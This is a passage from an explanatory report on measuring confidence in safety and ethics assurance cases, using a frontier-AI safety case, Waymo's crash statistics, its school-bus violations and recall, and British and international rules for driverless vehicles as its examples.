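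Graydon and Holloway also objected that scores can depend on how someone divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the developer splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, since arguments usually divide naturally. Their own formula offers a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the original subclaim's weight. Reviewers would have to insist on those weights, because with a plain average developers could raise the score by splitting their strongest claims.

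Bloomfield and Rushby offer no test of whether their figures are accurate. NASA's main complaint about earlier methods of calculating confidence was the lack of evidence for them, and it applies to their method as well.

### What practitioners do instead

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They mostly relied on reviews by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. One worried that a regulator who heard "86% confidence" would ask for proof of the 86%. Others thought people might trust a baseless number because engineers are right to trust numbers elsewhere.

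The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks. None of the 13 critics had clearly used a quantitative method on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. So the interviews explain why few people adopt these methods, but they are weak evidence about how well the methods work. The practitioners didn't object to assessing confidence in itself, since 16 of the 19 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended.

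Thirteen interviewees mentioned the extra work as a barrier. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated this work for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence. On average, they predicted 14 hours for a Bayesian network, 26 for a Dempster–Shafer method and 13 for Certus, their own method, which lets reviewers express belief in words. But they chose the timings by intuition. They allowed five minutes to judge each of about 130 pieces of evidence, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. At half an hour each, the total would be about 68 hours. Even that might be acceptable for a large project if the developers trusted the result, so the lack of trust seems to be the more serious obstacle.

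### A safety case for frontier AI

The seven-day promise is a small part of an argument that an AI model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* divides this part into seven components, including the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. Under either of the older rules, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% for the whole promise. The complete safety case has many more components, and 95% might not be enough for a system that could cause serious harm.

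Such high confidence would be hard to justify for any claim about future attackers. The company monitors for new kinds of attack because nobody can predict them, and for the same reason it is hard to estimate how likely the monitoring is to miss one. The researchers tried to make the input figures more reproducible by using large language models in place of human experts in a Delphi process, where a panel revises its estimates over several rounds. That would help when reviewers give different numbers, but reproducible figures may still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

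The researchers still recommend assessing confidence, because the process can improve the safety case even if the final number isn't credible. For example, a team that has to estimate the chance of detecting an attack within a day must decide what counts as detection and who would be on duty. The researchers also cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers weren't biased towards confirming that the system was safe. This is a good reason to have outsiders look for defeaters, but it doesn't show that calculating confidence helps their search.

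### When people agree on the facts

Some of this also applies to ethics assurance cases, which contain many factual claims. In PRAISE, for example, the claim that pedestrians will benefit may depend on a forecast of injuries, and reviewers can doubt that forecast for the same reasons as in any safety case.

Confidence is harder to calculate for the claim that a service shares its risks fairly. Suppose everyone on a ten-person panel accepts that robotaxis will cut injuries in a city from 40 a year to 30, but raise injuries to cyclists from 10 to 12. Seven members are 95% confident that this is fair, because fewer people get hurt. The other three are only 5% confident, because cyclists are hurt more often. The panel's average confidence is 68%. A second panel agrees that the service is fair as long as injuries to cyclists don't rise, but doesn't know whether they will, and all ten of its members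 are 68% confident. More data would help the second panel but not the first, whose members already agree on how many people will be hurt.

Bloomfield and Rushby's account of confidence helps to explain why. They consider all the scenarios that might be true given what the reviewers know. The claim is false in some of these, and evidence raises confidence by ruling those out. The members of the divided panel already agree about which scenario they are in but disagree about whether it is fair, so there is nothing left for evidence to rule out.

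People can be unsure about moral principles too. A panel member torn between reducing the total and protecting the cyclists might honestly say "60%". If moral claims can be true or false, that figure fits the definition of confidence as a subjective probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares confidence in a safety case with a weather forecaster's record of being right about sunny days, but nobody can keep such a record for principles of fairness.

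The formulas for combining confidence can also mislead in new ways. If two ethics panels are each 80% confident that a service is fair, the rule for diverse subclaims gives 96%. But if both panels considered only the total number of injuries, the second approval doesn't help answer the cyclists' objection. Suppose instead that a company claims to treat twenty groups fairly, with 95% confidence for nineteen of them and 5% for wheelchair users. The average is about 90%. In a safety case, such an average hides missing evidence. Here it also lets fair treatment of nineteen groups make up for unfair treatment of one, which a contractualist would reject. Bloomfield and Rushby's reviewers would presumably stop the argument before calculating anything, but only if they judged the wheelchair users' objection to be a good one.

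Graydon and Holloway suggest testing methods by checking whether different people get similar results for the same argument. That is a good test for an injury forecast, but people may get different results for a claim about fairness because they have different values, and a method that made them all agree could hide this. A company could therefore give a confidence figure for its forecast and record, beside the fairness claim, how many panel members rejected it and on what principle. The council could not tell from a single figure of 68% whether to wait for more data or talk to the cyclists.

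## What crash statistics show about the ethics of a robotaxi service

More data would help a council that doesn't know how many people a robotaxi service will injure, and one real service has now produced a lot of it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Few autonomous systems have such a long public record, so Waymo's is a good test of how far numbers can support an ethical claim.

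### How far a fleet has to drive

In 2016, when no developer had logged much more than a million autonomous miles, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked whether test-driving was a practical way to show that these cars were safe. American roads saw 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The earlier formula for a record without injuries works for deaths too. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate, *r*, a fleet must drive so many miles, *n*, that one with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

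e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if the fleet is involved in one death, and to about 578 million if it is involved in two. A developer with a million test miles had no hope of driving that far. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance the formula requires of a fleet involved in no deaths, but that doesn't mean it is close to showing that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

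The formula requires a record without deaths, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths. It counts them under "serious injury or worse" and says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Deaths can also be hard to classify. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not one of the five areas in Waymo's comparison, but anyone counting deaths there would have to decide whether to include a crash that another car started.

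The national rate of 1.09 is also the wrong comparison for a city fleet. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths per mile driven by everybody. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves its cars, so it has to compare itself with the per-driver rate. A fair human rate for fatal crashes would therefore be higher than the national one, other things being equal, and a fleet could beat it in fewer miles.

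The formula also treats the fleet as a single driver who never changes, but Waymo keeps replacing its software and pools the miles from all versions. A dangerous new release could therefore be on the road for months before it made much difference to a record of 271 million miles.

### Waymo and human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is stronger. The table compares the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars with the number Waymo would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

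| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury, in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury, in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for Waymo's low number of serious crashes, even though there were only three, or for the pedestrian result. A standard calculation for small counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the number of serious crashes we should expect over this distance. If 58 is the right figure for human drivers, the interval corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99%. The same calculation gives a range of about 84% to 97% for pedestrians.

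These intervals don't cover mistakes in the human figures, which take more judgement to estimate. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For the figure on any reported injury, it also assumes the police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%.

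The reduction also depends on the city. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 for human drivers, a reduction of 90%. In Los Angeles, the rates were 0.86 and 2.49, a reduction of 65%. A Los Angeles resident who read only the combined figure would overestimate the reduction there.

Average human drivers include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi can beat the average without driving as safely as a careful person. Waymo acknowledges this and says that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with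 modern safety features. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent, but insurance claims are a different kind of evidence from police reports.

Waymo's researchers developed the main comparison between its cars and human drivers. They published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal, and anyone can download the data. The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require every operator to file. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have pointed to limits in the data, including that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. This is a good reason not to apply the figures to very different roads, such as those in a village in winter. Within the cities, the injury-crash rate used for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear. The claim that its cars are involved in far fewer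 injury crashes than average drivers on those streets seems well supported.

### What a total can hide

A large fall in the total can still leave some people worse off. Suppose that a different robotaxi service reduces a city's injuries from 100 a year to 60:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The operator can truthfully advertise a 40% reduction even though pedestrian injuries have risen by 50%. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a more extreme case in which total road deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double. Pedestrians could object that the service makes other people safer by putting pedestrians in more danger, and the lower total does not resolve that objection.

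A routine statistical test could make this worse. If injuries happen independently, the fall from 100 to 60 is about 3.2 standard errors, so an analyst would call it significant. The rise from 20 to 30 is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the analyst would report "no significant change" for pedestrians. The city would need about two years of records from each side of the launch for the rise to reach two standard errors. Smaller groups nearly always have this problem because their numbers accumulate more slowly than the total.

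Waymo's figures allow this test for broad groups of road users, and they don't show the pattern. Injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and fell more for pedestrians than for road users overall. This is probably the most important ethical result in the data, because pedestrians are the most likely to bear risks from a service they never use.

The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Waymo had 88 with injuries, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. These collisions make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but about 17% of the human drivers' expected total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash makes up a larger share of the remaining crashes when its rate falls by less than the total rate, and a smaller share when it falls by more. Someone who looked only at the shares could therefore mistake a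 smaller improvement for a new danger.

Comparing neighbourhoods is harder because Waymo publishes its results by city. However, its downloadable data include its mileage and crash figures for human drivers in small map squares. The data also include postal codes for most of its crashes, except for a few months in 2025 when the federal form omitted the field. An outsider could therefore group postal codes by income and compare them, at least roughly.

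Waymo has too few crashes to reveal small differences in injury rates. A council that capped the ratio of injury rates between its poorest and richest districts at 1.2, as in the earlier example, would need roughly 240 injury crashes in each district to tell a ratio of 1.2 from equal rates. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that would take about 360 million miles in each district. With so few crashes, a ratio measured every year would move above and below the cap mostly by chance. The data are sparse because the service is fairly safe, so the council shouldn't wish for more. It could instead set a maximum injury rate for each district, or track more frequent events, such as hard braking near pedestrians, if it could guard against developers gaming them.

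Waymo's comparison groups all pedestrians together, so it does not provide even the broad test for children or wheelchair users. A council might want separate comparisons for these groups most of all, because the studies of street images found that detectors tend to miss children more often than adults. However, seven pedestrian injury crashes in total are too few to make those comparisons reliable yet.

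### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to wait. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating in October 2025.

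Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation of the fault. Its engineers had designed the software to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as an obstruction and move it out of the way, past the stop arm. Keeping clear of buses and stopping for school buses are both sensible requirements, but the engineers had apparently not made sure that the second, which protects children, took priority when they conflicted.

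At the time of the recall, Waymo had no reports of collisions from these incidents, and it said that the cars' systems for detecting people had kept working. If so, the violations added little or nothing to its crash rate. Austin also has some of Waymo's best figures. In 21 million miles there, its cars had no serious-injury crashes, while human drivers would have had three or four. They also had 84% fewer injury crashes of any kind than human drivers would have had. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the city's school district repeatedly asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons and was considering legal action.

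Waymo said it finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall, but the violations continued. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one in January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Because the assistant made the mistake, correcting the software's rule about obstruction would probably not have prevented the violation. Human drivers break this law too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus.

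In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. This is worrying but doesn't show that the fix made no difference. Waymo first released the recalled software in August 2025, about three months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the new investigation. If the cars had committed 10 violations in the first period and 15 in the second, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 60%. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and what share of them they passed.

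That share is also a number, so the school bus problem can be measured. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and the district counted them. A council could set a limit for these violations, just as it could for injuries. But to know what to count, it would first have to know that school buses mattered, and it could not have learned that from a low crash rate.

### Before and after the impact

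A crash rate also omits many of the circumstances of the crashes it counts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a stopped vehicle near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that the company's model predicted a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14.

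If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person would have. But the comparison starts from the situation the car was already in, apparently including its speed. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a given distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. Here the speed fell from 17 to about 6 miles per hour, so its square fell from 289 to about 36, a drop of about 253. On this rough calculation, a car that began braking at the same point from less than about 16 miles per hour would have stopped before reaching her. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might have slowed down before anyone ran out. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are supposed to behave around schools at drop-off time, which a comparison of reaction times doesn't address.

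A car's behavior after an impact can matter even more. In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. As Koopman and Widen describe it, the robotaxi braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. It then stopped, lost track of the person underneath it, and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian. Habli and colleagues note that Cruise's service in the city stopped that year after a series of pedestrian injuries.

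This would appear in a crash count like Waymo's as one crash with a serious injury. The count would be the same if the robotaxi had stayed still and the first impact alone had caused a serious injury. It also wouldn't distinguish between a collision that the robotaxi could hardly have avoided and a second manoeuvre that no decent driver would have made. According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. They reply that a driver who has just hit somebody has to find out where that person is before moving. Cruise's engineers could have known that without foreseeing this particular chain of events.

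Crash statistics also depend on how a company describes its crashes. Waymo's figures are based on federal reports that the company files itself, including its own estimate of how severe the injuries were. Waymo checks the most serious cases against police reports, and outsiders can look up individual crashes. But a council can't use a low crash rate to judge whether a company is candid, because the rate depends partly on the company's candour. The council could check this by comparing a sample of the reports with camera footage and hospital records.

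### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, think cases like these show a fault in how engineers define safety. The main safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. In practice, carmakers list hazards and reduce the risk from each. Waymo and Cruise have also promoted their services by comparing their overall harm with that of human drivers, a criterion known as positive risk balance.

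Under Koopman and Widen's alternative, a system is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it satisfies every constraint in a set. Doing less harm than human drivers may be one of them. The others come from law, ethics and the people whom the system could affect, and a good result on total harm can't make up for breaking them. Koopman and Widen also expand the meaning of "risk" to include patterns of harm, such as a shift of injuries from one group to another, even if no single injury would stand out.

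Under this definition, a constraint against shifting risk onto pedestrians would rule out the invented city's service even though it cut injuries from 100 to 60. The operator would have to fix the problem before claiming that the service was safe. The definition would also cover harm that occurs without a crash. San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of them injured a person, but people can die when a fire engine arrives late. Eleven of the 74 happened near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, although they point out that the fire department is also unusually busy there. The city would need to know how often robotaxis met fire engines in each district to tell whether they were more likely to interfere near the Tenderloin.

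Negligence law supports their view most clearly. Koopman and Widen discuss a recalled driving system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They imagine a study showing that this prevented enough rear-end collisions to make the roads safer overall. If such a car rolled through a stop sign and hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the pedestrian could still sue, and the study would be a poor defence. Likewise, a human driver can't excuse running a stop sign by citing thirty years without an accident. NHTSA takes a similar approach to recalls. It looks for particular defects and patterns of dangerous behaviour, and has not historically asked whether the vehicle does less harm overall. It opened its school bus investigation even though Waymo's injury figures were very good.

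The stop sign example also shows a difficulty with Koopman and Widen's definition, which provides no way to weigh a mistaken constraint against the injuries it causes. If rolling through stop signs really made everyone safer, including pedestrians, the only reasonable objection would seem to be that companies shouldn't decide for themselves which laws to obey, and the better response would be to change the law.

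The definitions also leave open who may impose a constraint. If every affected group could, one group could demand that its own risk never rise at all, and a service that would prevent a hundred serious injuries might fail that constraint because it caused one more in that group. This is Hansson's problem of everyone having a veto over everyone else's driving. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion, and somebody would have to decide which constraints were reasonable before a safety case could use them.

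All of this may not belong under the word "safety". Porter and colleagues treat safety as part of ethics, whereas Koopman and Widen treat ethical constraints as part of safety. Koopman and Widen do so because companies that want to comply with a standard cheaply will read its definitions as narrowly as they can, and may ignore anything outside the definition of safety. But a council that read "acceptably safe" in a report might not realise that the phrase included a judgement about fairness, or know who had made that judgement. The choice of word matters much less if the safety case lists each constraint separately, with its source.

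### What it costs to wait

Defenders of fast deployment reply that constraints and investigations take time, and that human drivers keep injuring people in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that introducing autonomous cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the injuries a suspension could cause. In its four largest areas, its cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 3.5 million a week. They have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If people drove those miles instead, a month's suspension would lead to nearly 50 more injury crashes, about three of them serious. A contractualist can't dismiss this estimate as merely adding up harms to different people, because each injured person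 would have a complaint against the suspension, and it might be as strong as any complaint against the service.

The calculation assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person. Waymo makes the same assumption when it announces that "at least 841 people" have avoided injury, and it also assumes that each crash it prevented would have injured at least one person. Whether the service increases crashes overall depends on how much human driving it replaces. At an 82% reduction, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced and still be in fewer injury crashes. But if its passenger would otherwise have taken a train, it replaces no driving, and every mile adds a little risk. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue, on its safety page, that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%. Koopman and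 Widen also worry about robotaxis taking passengers from public transport, which is much safer than cars and depends on having enough passengers. A survey of how passengers used to travel would improve the estimate more than data from another million miles of driving.

The argument about delay is strongest against keeping a safer fleet off the road altogether and much weaker against narrow restrictions, which are what most of the critics in these cases have asked for. The Austin school district wanted the cars to stop only during certain hours on school days. Suppose Waymo drives 300,000 miles a week in Austin, a fifth of them during those hours. At the local difference of 2.73 injury crashes per million miles, the restriction would lead to about one more injury crash every six weeks during term. Somebody might reasonably decide that this was too many, but a full suspension would lead to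 far more, and the district could weigh the extra crashes against the danger to children who step out because they trust the stop arm.

### What a council could claim

A council preparing an ethics assurance case could rely on Waymo's figures most for the claim that pedestrians don't bear risk without benefit. In the earlier illustration of PRAISE, the operator forecast 2 fewer pedestrian injuries out of 40, which would have taken decades of records to confirm. The fall in Waymo's figures, from 93 injury crashes to 7, is far too large to be due to chance. A pedestrian in those cities who never takes a robotaxi is probably safer when one replaces a human driver. The company can therefore tell her that she probably benefits, which the developers of manoeuvre B could not tell the cyclist.

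The claim that risk is distributed equitably would have less support. The figures are some evidence for it for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as groups, but the council would have to rely on other evidence, or none, for poor districts, children and disabled people. The council would also have to judge whether a large benefit for everyone can be fair when some cities or groups gain much more than others.

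Crash figures are largely irrelevant to claims about autonomy and respect because they don't measure how the company treated people. The Austin school district's request to keep the cars away at certain hours would be a defeater for the claim that nobody could reasonably reject the service as it operated there. Waymo couldn't resolve it by citing 841 fewer injury crashes, since the district was not asking for a return to human drivers all day. It could resolve it by showing that its cars now wait for every stopped school bus, or by accepting the restriction on school days. If it refused to do either, it would have to explain to parents why the extra rides were worth the risk to their children.

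## Who decides what level of risk is acceptable

Waymo and the Austin school district could agree on how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars had passed and still disagree about how many were acceptable. A threshold settles such disagreements, at least for practical purposes, by combining a measurement with a judgement about what people should have to tolerate. Laws and standards often assign the measurement and the judgement to different people, and they vary in how much of the judgement they write down in advance.

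### Reasonable practicability

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died underground. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so a measure may be compulsory even if the burden somewhat outweighs the benefit.

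To compare money with deaths, analysts use the "value of preventing a fatality", which reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and we would expect one fewer death, so the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million. British officials have used figures of roughly that size.

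Suppose a robotaxi operator could fit a sensor that detects children earlier. It would cost £5,000 for each of 2,000 cars, or £10 million in total. Whether the operator has to fit it depends on how many deaths it would prevent while the cars are in service:

| Deaths prevented | Value at £2 million each | Cost divided by value | Does the operator have to fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | £12 million | 0.8 | Yes |
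| 2 | £4 million | 2.5 | Yes, unless 2.5 is grossly disproportionate |
| 0.1 | £200,000 | 50 | Almost certainly not |

In the middle row, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensor, but the British test might require it. The law sets no ratio at which a disproportion becomes gross. The calculation is therefore enough to decide the cases at either end, but the operator has to judge those in between, and a regulator or a court may later overrule that judgement.

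Analysts also make ethical judgements before they calculate anything. If they set a separate value on preventing a death in each district, based on what its residents would pay, the value would be lower in poor districts because people with little money can't offer much. They can avoid this by using one value for everybody. That seems right, but it is an ethical decision that they can't derive from surveys of what people would pay.

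### When risk moves from one group to another

The calculation would give the same answer if the sensor saved two passengers instead of two children. In *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems*, Menon and Alexander note that many British safety documents outside the nuclear industry give little guidance on how to balance one risk against another. They require developers to justify explicitly any transfer of risk from some people to others by an autonomous system, even if the overall risk falls.

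One of their examples is a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting somebody. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year in a city, 30 of them small. If driverless cars injured 50, 25 of them small, small pedestrians would be safer, although their share of the injuries would rise from 30% to 50%. If the cars injured 70, 40 of them small, small pedestrians would be in more danger.

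Menon and Alexander want a justification in both cases. In the first, a small pedestrian benefits from the cars but can still ask why the software singles out people of her size. The second needs a much stronger justification, because small pedestrians face more risk so that everyone else can be safer.

A transfer of risk is not always wrong. Menon and Alexander compare it with compulsory vaccination, which reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people. However, those people can find out what the vaccine does, while pedestrians are unlikely to know which principles a passing car follows. Menon and Alexander therefore suggest that the car's certification could include an explanation of its ethical behaviour.

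They also argue that reasonable practicability doesn't take into account benefits other than safety. For example, software that detects hackers may make a system more secure but its safety harder to demonstrate, and the gain in security can't justify a higher safety risk. By the same reasoning, an operator couldn't defend a more dangerous robotaxi on the grounds that it gives blind people more freedom. A team using PRAISE could weigh that benefit against the risk.

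The argument for deploying early, before the cars are as safe as they could be, has a similar problem. Menon and Alexander agree that tolerating a higher risk now might save lives in the long run. But they want that choice defended explicitly in the safety case, since in the meantime the developers may be unable to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

### Which human driver?

Rules for automated driving often compare the car with a human driver, which avoids putting a price on lives. The result can depend on the choice of driver. Suppose careful people drive 90% of a city's miles and have 2 injury crashes per million miles, while drunk or distracted people drive the other 10% and have 22. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4. A robotaxi with 3 injury crashes per million miles has a crash rate 25% lower than the average driver's and 50% higher than a careful driver's.

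That robotaxi would pass a test of positive risk balance against the average driver, the comparison used in a white paper from BMW Group, Volkswagen, Intel and other companies. In its 2017 report, Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving also made licensing conditional on a positive balance of risks compared with human driving. But even with a positive balance, the commission said, software may not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition when a crash is unavoidable, or offset one victim against another. It also said that the people who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice those who are not involved.

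The commission did allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but such programming is hard to distinguish from offsetting. Manoeuvre B in the earlier example had the lowest total risk but put all of it on the cyclist. A developer could call a planner that always picks B "general programming to reduce injuries", and the cyclist could reply that the car is sacrificing her to protect its passenger. She can base this argument on the commission's limits but not on a comparison of total risk, and somebody still has to judge whether it succeeds.

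### The British standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver, and that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the closing date as 9 September.

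The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft, describes past disagreement about the standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

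The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver. The department argues that industry could not measure a higher standard, and that setting one would probably delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, police records are unreliable in some areas, and nobody can know a vehicle's collision record before it has been on the road.

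These are good reasons not to make a collision rate a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons not to publish a target for later. The Act already requires the Secretary of State to report every year on how the vehicles are performing, including whether they have made the roads safer, and officials will need some numerical benchmark to assess that. The government has also set a target for the roads as a whole, a 65% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035.

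The draft has ten principles, mostly about behaviour, instead of a number. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond safely to the emergency services. British officials have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. This makes the standard easier to test, but the department also has to assume that cars which behave like careful drivers will have few crashes. A machine may drive smoothly during an examination and still make rare mistakes that no human would make.

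The sixth principle covers the distribution of risk. In its commentary, the department says that improving road safety should not make any group less safe. Under the principle itself, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The service in the earlier example, which cuts total injuries but raises injuries to cyclists from 10 a year to 12, fails the test in the commentary but might pass the one in the principle, which doesn't define "disproportionate". The Secretary of State makes the final decision about a vehicle and must have "particular regard" to the principles.

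### Thresholds made of words

The first international rules for fully driverless vehicles also set no numerical pass mark. The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what this involves: an audited safety management system, credible tests, a device that records safety data, and monitoring after launch.

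The manufacturer must bring this evidence together in a safety case. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The forum adopted a regulation under each of two treaties, which may be why estimates of the starting date differ. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while the Department for Transport expected early 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country would then have to implement one of the two texts, the global technical regulation, through its own regulatory process.

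Authorities interpret "competent and careful" differently. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its work on automated lane keeping, takes it to mean a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Proposed UN guidance leaves more to manufacturers, who would explain how they had worked out and applied the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both, and the guidance would not presume that any approach was better.

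That freedom makes sense for a new technology, since a single test might suit one company's design and not another's. It also gives a company a reason to choose the approach that makes its car look safest. The British draft limits this by requiring any comparison to use data that adequately represent drivers who are unimpaired, paying attention and following the rules. The robotaxi with 3 injury crashes per million miles could not pass by comparison with an average that includes drunk drivers. However, this requirement will be hard to apply because, as Waymo acknowledges, good mileage data for careful drivers are lacking.

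UL 4600 has no pass mark, and a developer has to propose and defend its own definition of "acceptably safe" for its vehicle.

| Rule | What somebody has to measure | What somebody has to argue | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable practicability | The risk a measure would remove, and its cost | Any measure left out would have been grossly disproportionate | The employer, then a regulator or court |
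| German Ethics Commission | Harm compared with human driving | The balance is positive, and the software does not offset victims | The licensing authority |
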